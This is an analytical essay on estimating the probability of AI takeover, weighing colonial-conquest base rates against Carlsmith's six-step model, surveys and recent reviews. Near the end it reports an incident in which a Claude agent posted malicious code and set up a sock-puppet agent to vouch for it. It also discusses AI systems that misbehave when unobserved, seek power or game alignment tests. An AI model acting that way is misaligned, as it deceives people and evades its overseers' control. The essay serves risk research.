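Guive Assadi makes a related argument against the colonial precedents in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He wants people to give AI systems property rights so that the systems have a stake in protecting everyone's property. He notes that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their titles and lands until 1948, after the British had left. The closest match to the worst fears about AI is Tasmania, where British settlement destroyed most of the Aboriginal population. Assadi thinks Tasmania is a poor guide, partly because its people had been isolated for thousands of years, which made the gap in technology enormous. They had also never shared a system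 of property with the settlers, whereas AI systems would start out inside the human economy.

The host, Daniel Filan, replied that the gap between AI and humans would presumably become that large at some point. The two men also discussed the Cherokee, who are an awkward case for both Assadi and Zabel. The Cherokee took up American-style farming and government, much as Zabel recommends in the list, and the United States took their land anyway. Assadi thinks this was unjust and also irrational, because it taught other nations not to trust American promises. He may be right, but a forecast still has to account for the possibility that conquerors will act irrationally.

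These comparisons are more useful for judging how bad a takeover would be than how likely it is. Newcomers ended up in control of Mexico, New Zealand, Australia and Tasmania, so each would count as a takeover if it met the other conditions. A ruler who stays on the throne but no longer decides foreign policy has still lost control. Bargaining power should lower the takeover rate only if it sometimes prevents takeovers, as it arguably did in Japan.

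### Built by its hosts, and faster than they are

AI developers can design and test their systems, whereas colonised peoples had no chance to do this with the newcomers. Shulman described how developers might use this advantage in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). They begin with weaker systems, which can't reliably tell when they would get away with misbehaving. Developers can set up situations that tempt a system to lie or seize control, then train away whatever bad behaviour appears. They may also learn to detect lies by examining a system's internal workings.

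Shulman also explained why this advantage might not last. A system that always knew when it was being watched could misbehave only when it wasn't. As systems become smarter than people and work in huge numbers, people will be unable to supervise everything they do. An AI system can also be copied, while Pizarro had 168 men and had to wait for ships to bring more. Copies may also be harder to deter than soldiers. Training constantly creates and discards copies, so Shulman thinks the goals that survive it may include little concern for any one copy. A threat to destroy most copies might then do little to deter them, provided that some copies and the means to rebuild would remain.

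There are reasons to adjust the colonial rate both up and down, and to get a number, the forecaster has to decide how large each adjustment should be. Whether AI would have hostile goals is a separate question, which model-based forecasts address directly.

### Multiplying the odds

One method is to convert the rate to odds and multiply them by a factor for each difference. A rate of 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the forecaster thinks that AI's speed doubles the odds of a takeover, and that human design and testing divide them by three. The result is

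3/7 × 2 × 1/3 = 2/7,

or 2 to 7, which is a probability of 22 percent.

Multiplying the odds works better than multiplying the probability because the result can't exceed 100 percent. Doubling a probability of 60 percent gives 120 percent, whereas doubling the equivalent odds of 3 to 2 gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

Under Bayes' rule, the factor for a feature that varies across historical cases is the share of takeovers that had it divided by the share of failures that had it. Suppose 60 percent of takeovers and 20 percent of failures had strong local allies. A new venture with such allies gets a factor of 3. One without them gets a factor of one-half, because 40 percent of takeovers and 80 percent of failures lacked them. With a good list of cases, a forecaster could estimate these factors by counting.

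History has no cases from which to estimate the effects of speed or human design, because no colonists thought a thousand times faster than the people they colonized or were designed by them. The factors of 2 for speed and one-third for human design are therefore guesses, and other guesses are just as easy to defend. The estimated probability of disempowerment is 53 percent if speed multiplies the odds by 4 and human design divides them by 1.5, but 4 percent if speed makes no difference and human design divides the odds by 10.

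The factors can also overlap. Speed, copying and better software are partly the same advantage, since a system that works ten times faster does as much work as ten slower copies. Giving each its own factor counts some of that advantage more than once. For features found in the historical record, the forecaster can avoid this by estimating the second factor only from cases that have the first. For AI, the forecaster has to settle for one factor covering everything that lets AI do more work than people.

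### Counting each case for less

To multiply the odds, a forecaster must know whether a difference between colonists and AI makes disempowerment more or less likely. Often the forecaster knows only that the historical cases are a poor guide, and then it makes more sense to count each case as less than a full observation.

Medical statisticians have a standard tool for this. When a new trial has few patients, they may want to use results from an earlier trial of the same treatment without trusting them completely. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a "power prior", in which a number expresses how uncertain the old data are. That number is a discount weight, *w*, which usually runs from 0 (ignore the old data) to 1 (trust them fully). The statistician raises the probability of the old data to the power *w*. For *k* takeovers in *n* trials,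 that gives

[*p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)]^*w* = *p*^(*wk*) (1 − *p*)^(*w*(*n*−*k*)),

which is the same as having seen *wk* takeovers in *wn* trials. With a Beta prior worth *a* imaginary takeovers and *b* imaginary failures, the estimate is therefore

(*wk* + *a*) / (*wn* + *a* + *b*).

*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) gives this form of the rule for yes-or-no outcomes.

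Suppose 3 of 12 trials ended in takeover, a plain rate of 25 percent. The table compares a uniform prior with a more sceptical one that has a mean of 1 percent and carries as much weight as 10 trials (*a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9).

| Weight on each case | Trials the record counts for | Estimate, uniform prior | Estimate, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 29% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 31% | 10% |
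| 0.1 | 1.2 | 41% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |

With the uniform prior, discounting the historical conquests makes AI look more dangerous, because it pulls the estimate back towards 50 percent, as it did for the chartered companies. The two forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of two at full weight and by a factor of eleven at one-tenth weight, although both forecasters have used the same twelve cases in the same way.

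The estimate is a weighted average of the historical rate and the prior's mean, in which the historical rate's share is *wn*/(*wn* + *a* + *b*). With the sceptical prior, that share is 55 percent at full weight but only 11 percent at one-tenth weight. When the cases are heavily discounted, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so it is wrong to say that the figure "comes from history", and the prior needs at least as much defence as the list of conquests.

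As a new medical trial proceeds, doctors can check whether its patients fare like the earlier ones and adjust the weight they give the earlier data. Bennett and colleagues note that it is still hard to fix a weight before the new results arrive. When statisticians estimate the weight from the data, Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) found in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, the method can give the earlier data no weight, but never full weight. Forecasters of AI takeover have no new results to compare with the historical ones, so they have to choose the weight by judgement.

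A forecaster can give different sources different weights, as in the methods that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews. This is sensible, but the forecaster must again choose which reference class to favour. Suppose all three takeovers came from 4 Spanish expeditions and none from 8 trading companies. With the sceptical prior, a forecaster who gives the expeditions a weight of 0.1 and the companies 0.5 gets an estimate of 2.8 percent. Swapping the weights gives 12.5 percent.

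### Catching an adjustment made to order

With either method, forecasters can reach the answer they want, sometimes without noticing. Six modest-sounding factors of 1.5 raise a probability of 30 percent to 83 percent if they all multiply the odds, and lower it to 3.6 percent if they all divide them. There are plausible arguments on both sides, so an auditor should be suspicious of a list on which every difference between colonists and AI favours the same conclusion.

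A forecaster can test the adjustments by changing the starting rate. Suppose the forecaster starts at 30 percent and adjusts to 5 percent by dividing the odds by about eight. An auditor then says that the count was wrong and the rate should have been 9 percent. The same factors would now give about 1.2 percent. If the forecaster instead finds reasons to weaken the adjustments and arrives at 5 percent again, the forecaster had already settled on that answer, and the historical cases did not affect it. The test works best if one person estimates the factors before another reveals the rate.

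The auditor can also try the factors on old cases. Someone who multiplies the odds by four for superior technology should be willing to do the same for Hernando de Soto, who had horses and steel and conquered nothing. Factors that would have predicted success for de Soto and defeat for the Company in Bengal don't deserve much trust when applied to AI. (One or two misses prove little, because even good odds sometimes lose.)

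For discount weights, a formula from Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, helps to show what a weight implies. If the historical rate is *p* and the true new rate is *q*, the weight that gives the best predictions is about

*w* = 1 / (1 + 2*nD*), where *D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* measures how far apart the two rates are. When they are equal, *D* is zero and the old cases should get full weight. For 12 trials with a rate of 25 percent, the best weight is about 0.85 if the true rate for AI is 20 percent, 0.31 if it is 10 percent and 0.07 if it is 1 percent. Adding more old cases doesn't help much if their rate is far from the new one. In one of Reznik's examples, where the old rate is 30 percent and the new one is 50 percent, a thousand old observations are worth only about six, and using them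 at full weight would be much worse than discarding them.

A forecaster can't use the formula to choose the weight for AI, because it requires the rate that the forecaster is trying to find. It is also only approximate for samples this small. But an auditor can start with a chosen weight and use the formula to work out which rates for AI would justify it. With these 12 trials, a weight of one-tenth suits someone who thinks the true rate for AI is around 2.5 percent or around 67 percent. A forecaster who chose one-tenth because it sounded cautious should be able to say which of those rates is closer to the truth, and why.

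## Weighing the historical estimate against model-based forecasts

Cortés wanted to rule Mexico, so a takeover rate estimated from his expedition takes the motive as given. AI developers are trying to build systems with no such ambition, and people disagree widely about how often developers will fail. A model-based forecast can estimate that failure rate as a separate step.

### Carlsmith's six steps

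*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, set the pattern for these forecasts. Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, described six steps that would together lead to catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
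| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power against their makers' intentions are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

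Carlsmith rounded the total to 5 percent. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Anyone interested only in disempowerment can stop at the fifth step of his estimate.

He found the third step especially hard to judge. He expected fully trustworthy systems to be very difficult to build, because developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought testing would expose many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but he considered this a fairly specific kind of behaviour and expected developers to watch for it.

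The fifth step is uncertain for a different reason. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Carlsmith therefore saw a large gap between damage on that scale and the end of human control, with time for recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban.

He asked readers to treat his numbers as very rough. When he tried low and high figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for routes that the six steps miss, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity.

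Forecasts with many steps have a known bias too. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to pull the total down. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and ten give 11 percent, even if the extra four only spell out what the first six already implied. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument in three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also comes to about 5 percent. But he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it, and he admits the exercise does little to remove the bias.

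In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent but left the six probabilities in the text unchanged. The first two steps have since become much closer to certain, because companies now compete hard to build AI systems that make plans and carry them out. If those two steps are certain and the other four probabilities stay the same, the total is 9.9 percent.

### Where the conquests fit

The conquerors' record is mainly evidence about the fifth step, how often newcomers who seek power end up with it. Laplace's rule gives a success rate of 80 percent if we count only the three conquerors, 36 percent if we add six failed expeditions, and 24 percent if we add twelve. The table shows the effect of replacing Carlsmith's 40 percent with each of these rates.

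| Source of the fifth step | Fifth step | Total with Carlsmith's other figures | Total if the first two steps are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's judgement | 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Three conquests, twelve failures | 24% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Three conquests, six failures | 36% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Three conquests, no failures | 80% | 10.3% | 19.8% |

Even a rate of 100 percent for the fifth step would raise Carlsmith's original total only to 12.8 percent, because he thinks the first four steps probably won't all happen. Someone who gives 24 or 36 percent as the probability of AI disempowerment is in effect treating those four steps as certain. They are assuming that developers will build powerful AI, fail to align it and release it anyway, and that it will then seek power on a huge scale. All of that may happen, but the conquest of Mexico is not evidence that it will.

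The historical rate doesn't fit the fifth step perfectly either. That step starts after AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the closest colonial equivalent is a commander who has captured a ruler or won his first battles. A success rate counted from the landing probably understates his chances. But the step ends with nearly all of humanity permanently out of power, which goes far beyond the fall of Peru, so the same rate could instead be too high. The historical record can't show which error is larger.

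The step also covers all misaligned systems together, while the historical rate is for a single expedition. If five independent attempts each had a 24 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 75 percent, which would raise the total from 3.1 to 9.6 percent.

Chartered companies need different treatment because many of them never tried to rule anyone. One takeover among 20 companies gave 9 percent by Laplace's rule, which combines the chance that a newcomer seeks power with the chance that it succeeds. Using that figure in the fifth step would lower the estimate twice for lack of ambition, because steps three and four already account for the possibility that AI doesn't seek power. If only ten of the 20 companies had sought power (an invented figure), the rate for those ten would be 2/12, or 17 percent.

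History can also inform the other steps. Carlsmith expects smaller AI disasters to come first, and his report mentions several cases in which people held back from a technology. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people avoid cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. Climate change is his example of poor international coordination. With a proper list of such cases, a forecaster could estimate how often warnings lead to an effective response. This list would be more useful than a longer list of conquistadors, because it would cover people dealing with dangers they had created themselves.

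### What surveys and tournaments add

The best-known survey figure for disempowerment comes from 2023, when 1,321 AI researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because some researchers gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with those of an audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, whose mean before the event was 50.5 percent. The gap is poor evidence that expert opinion has changed, because the audience chose to attend and was not a sample of AI researchers, and the question was worded slightly differently.

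*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a smaller group of 272 experts, who answered three rounds of questions about 24 AI risks in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they thought a catastrophe by 2030 was more than 10 percent likely if things went on as usual. With practical safety measures, five risks still exceeded 10 percent, including the centralisation of power. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. An event of that size might not complete Carlsmith's fourth step, so these numbers are not necessarily worse than his.

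Experts also give substantially different answers when a survey frames its questions differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The same review describes a regular panel of experts whose median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is compatible with almost any probability of disempowerment.

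Surveys don't show whose opinions are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast both near-term events and long-term threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

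The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since been settled. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent.

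The tournament weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but it doesn't make a strong case for deferring to anyone else, including the specialists, who gave higher estimates of AI risk. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the specialists were even further off than the superforecasters on green hydrogen and carbon capture. More importantly, people's accuracy on the near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

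The tournament also gives the outside view some support. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right, but would have missed the conquest of Mexico.

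### Evidence from existing AI systems

Carlsmith had to imagine the systems in his model, but forecasters can now examine some systems directly. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims. It resembles Carlsmith's forecast but gives most probabilities in words. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

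METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

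Most of the reassurance comes from Carlsmith's fifth step, because the models would probably fail if they tried to take over, as the Company's 25 men at Madras would have in 1655. That reassurance will weaken as AI improves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

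Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, is far more worried about the near future. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and you or I would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the US military.

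A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him about the next year alone. Christiano thought the risk of takeover was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and that the chance of superintelligence within the year was perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

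Christiano's two numbers form a simple model, which implies that superintelligent AI would take over at least 30 percent of the time, assuming that no weaker AI could do so within the year. This happens to match the rate for Mexico, Peru and six failed expeditions, but Christiano's figure covers both whether the AI would seek control and whether it would get it, while the Spanish figure covers only whether an attempt succeeds.

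Christiano's reasons come from AI, not colonial history. Constantin reports that they include hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an incident that Christiano used in the lecture. During a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software. When a human obstructed it, the agent set up a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The incident is evidence about Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, about which the conquests provide little evidence.

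A forecast for a single year is very sensitive to timing, though. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. His views are also not independent of the earlier forecasts. Carlsmith thanked him, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky for comments on the 2021 report, and noted that most of the people Carlsmith talked to about AI risk were already concerned about it. When people who have discussed the subject for years share similar worries, they count as fewer independent opinions than there are people.

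### How far the case for base rates reaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often illustrated the outside view with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook for Israeli schools, and its members guessed that they would need about two more years. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

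Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later turned this lesson into a procedure. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average for the reference class:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where *r* is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the actual results. If past estimates were perfect, *r* is 1 and the class average drops out. If they were worthless, *r* is 0 and only the average counts. With a historical rate of 30 percent and a model's 5 percent, an *r* of 0.8 gives 10 percent.

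This method of choosing the weight requires a measured value of *r*, which nobody has for AI takeovers. A publisher can compare hundreds of old schedules with delivery dates, but there are no old forecasts of AI takeover to compare with results. The formula also assumes that the new case belongs to the class. Lovallo and Kahneman accepted that a class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and advised planners to look at more than one.

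Philip Tetlock, who ran the contests that first identified superforecasters, also advises people to start from a base rate and then adjust for the details. Forecasters in those contests became measurably more accurate after brief training that included this advice. But the contest questions were mostly about world politics and economics, and most had answers within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell close to chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

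Nobody has shown that the method works for events without precedent, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect enough of them for a test. One argument for applying it to such events anyway is that people who imagine a future in detail tend to overlook the many other ways things could go. This should be an even bigger problem when the future is unfamiliar. Carlsmith had this worry about his own scenario, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of that type are generally wrong.

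Suspicion of detailed stories about the future is itself a kind of base rate, and it lowers the estimated probability of AI disempowerment. The conquistadors' takeovers provide another base rate, which may raise it. So a forecaster advised to start from a base rate still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

### The case against using either number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI as Normal Technology*, think that neither base rates nor models can produce a probability of AI catastrophe reliable enough to guide policy. They argue that base rates fail because existential risk from AI has no good reference class, and that models fail because no theory connects an AI system to the end of human control in the way that physics connects an asteroid's orbit to an impact. In their view, forecasters can then only express personal judgement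 as a number, and nobody can measure their skill at judging such rare events.

If no AI takeover happens, that outcome will barely help us choose between two low forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of takeover at 1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. The first has given "no takeover" a probability of 99 percent and the second 95 percent, so its occurrence would favour the first by a factor of only 1.04. It would take about 50 independent events of the same kind, none ending in takeover, to favour the first by a factor of eight, but AI more capable than humans will arrive only once.

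Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count these probabilities among such beliefs.

One reply is that governments can't avoid the question by declining to estimate the risk. Carlsmith points out that actions are often bets about the future, even when nobody has written down a forecast. A government that lets development continue unchecked is betting that the risk is low enough, and it imposes that bet on people who reasonably disagree. He also thinks a rough number makes disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk", which two people can accept even if one means 2 percent and the other means 40 percent.

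Some policies need a more precise risk estimate than others. Suppose a safety measure is justified whenever the risk is above 1 percent. Estimates of 3, 5 and 10 percent all support it, so policymakers don't need to settle how many failed expeditions to count. If the measure is justified only above 7 percent, the decision could depend on that count, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should make policy this way.

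Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, shares some of their doubts about the evidence. She says the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. But she still worries about the risk, and wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that others don't have to rely on opaque judgement. Publishing more evidence seems a better response to weak evidence than giving up on estimates, although it doesn't make today's estimates more reliable.

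### History only as proof of possibility

Others would give the historical rate no weight and keep Cortés only as proof that a small group can take over a large society. For Carlsmith's model, this implies only that nobody should set the probability of the fifth step to zero on the grounds that such takeovers never happen.

Giving the historical rate no weight is reasonable for someone who thinks Spanish soldiers and AI systems have too little in common. But the forecast would then have to stay the same even if historians found 300 more failed expeditions, or 30 more successful ones. Someone who would change their figure for the fifth step after such a discovery is already giving the historical rate some weight, and might as well say how much.

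### Averaging in the right place

Suppose a forecaster gives history a weight of one-fifth. The model's total is 5 percent, and the rate from Mexico, Peru and six failed expeditions is 30 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%,

and averaging the log-odds gives about 7 percent. Either way, the conquests raise the forecast.

But the 30 percent is a rate for newcomers who were already seeking wealth and power, so it should be compared with the model's 40 percent for the fifth step, not with its total. Averaging the two with the same weights as before gives 38 percent for the step and 4.9 percent overall, so the historical evidence now lowers the forecast slightly.

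| Weight on history | Averaging totals, probabilities | Averaging totals, log-odds | Averaging within the fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5.1% |
| One-fifth | 10% | 7% | 4.9% |
| One-half | 17.5% | 13% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 3.9% |

Where the forecaster averages in the historical estimate therefore matters more than how much weight it gets. Within the fifth step, even giving history full weight changes the total by little more than one percentage point. If the forecaster averages the totals instead, full weight on history multiplies the forecast by six, because it drops every step about whether AI would be misaligned.

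Averaging two overall probabilities makes sense when both cover the whole question. The rate for chartered companies comes closer to doing so than the rate for conquistadors, because it includes companies that never sought power. Giving the companies' 9 percent rate one-fifth of the weight would raise a 5 percent forecast to 5.8 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all forecasts in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but those forecasters had all answered the same questions.

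### Counting the conquests twice

Averaging the historical estimate with a model-based forecast counts the history twice if the forecaster has already used it, as AI forecasters often probably have. Kokotajlo wrote the best-known essay on the conquistadors, so his 70 percent for AI catastrophe presumably reflects what he learned from them. Shulman, who has compared the helpers in an AI takeover to Cortés's allies, commented on Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith also says that he tried to include "outside view" considerations in his figures, if only hazily.

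If a forecaster gives the conquests one-fifth of the weight in the fifth step, and someone else then mixes them in again at one-fifth, their total weight is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 percent. This double counting is harder to notice in an average of several forecasts by people who have all read the same essay, because each forecast seems to confirm the historical rate independently.

The best protection is to ask forecasters to estimate the fifth step before anyone mentions a conquest. This is hardly possible with people who have worked on AI risk for years, but they can say what they would have answered if Cortés had died in Tenochtitlán and Pizarro had never sailed. If their answer wouldn't change, the conquests probably had little influence on it, and adding them afterwards is legitimate.

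### Reasons to change the weight

Better historical work would justify giving the historical estimate more weight. A list of a hundred armed expeditions, compiled without regard to outcome, would narrow the range for the fifth step. It would help even more if some feature, such as strong local allies, predicted success across the list and AI systems clearly had an equivalent. More evidence that AI systems seek power would make the conquests more relevant, because the argument would then shift from whether AI systems would seek power to whether they could succeed. But that evidence would be a reason to raise the probabilities for steps three and four, not to replace the model with the historical rate.

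The historical estimate should get less weight if AI systems have a very large lead in capability. Conquests by a few hundred men with horses are less relevant to the chances of systems that can think much faster than people and copy themselves at will. Direct evidence should also replace the conquests wherever it exists. For the models that Anthropic had in July, a test of what they could do was far more informative than anything about Pizarro.

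There is also a growing record of incidents involving AI systems. The agent that invented a helpful user was pursuing a narrow task, not trying to run the world, but a public list of such incidents, with how far each got and who stopped it, would be more relevant than any historical expedition. Even if people regained control within a day in every case, neither that list nor the conquest of Mexico would show what would happen with a much more capable system.
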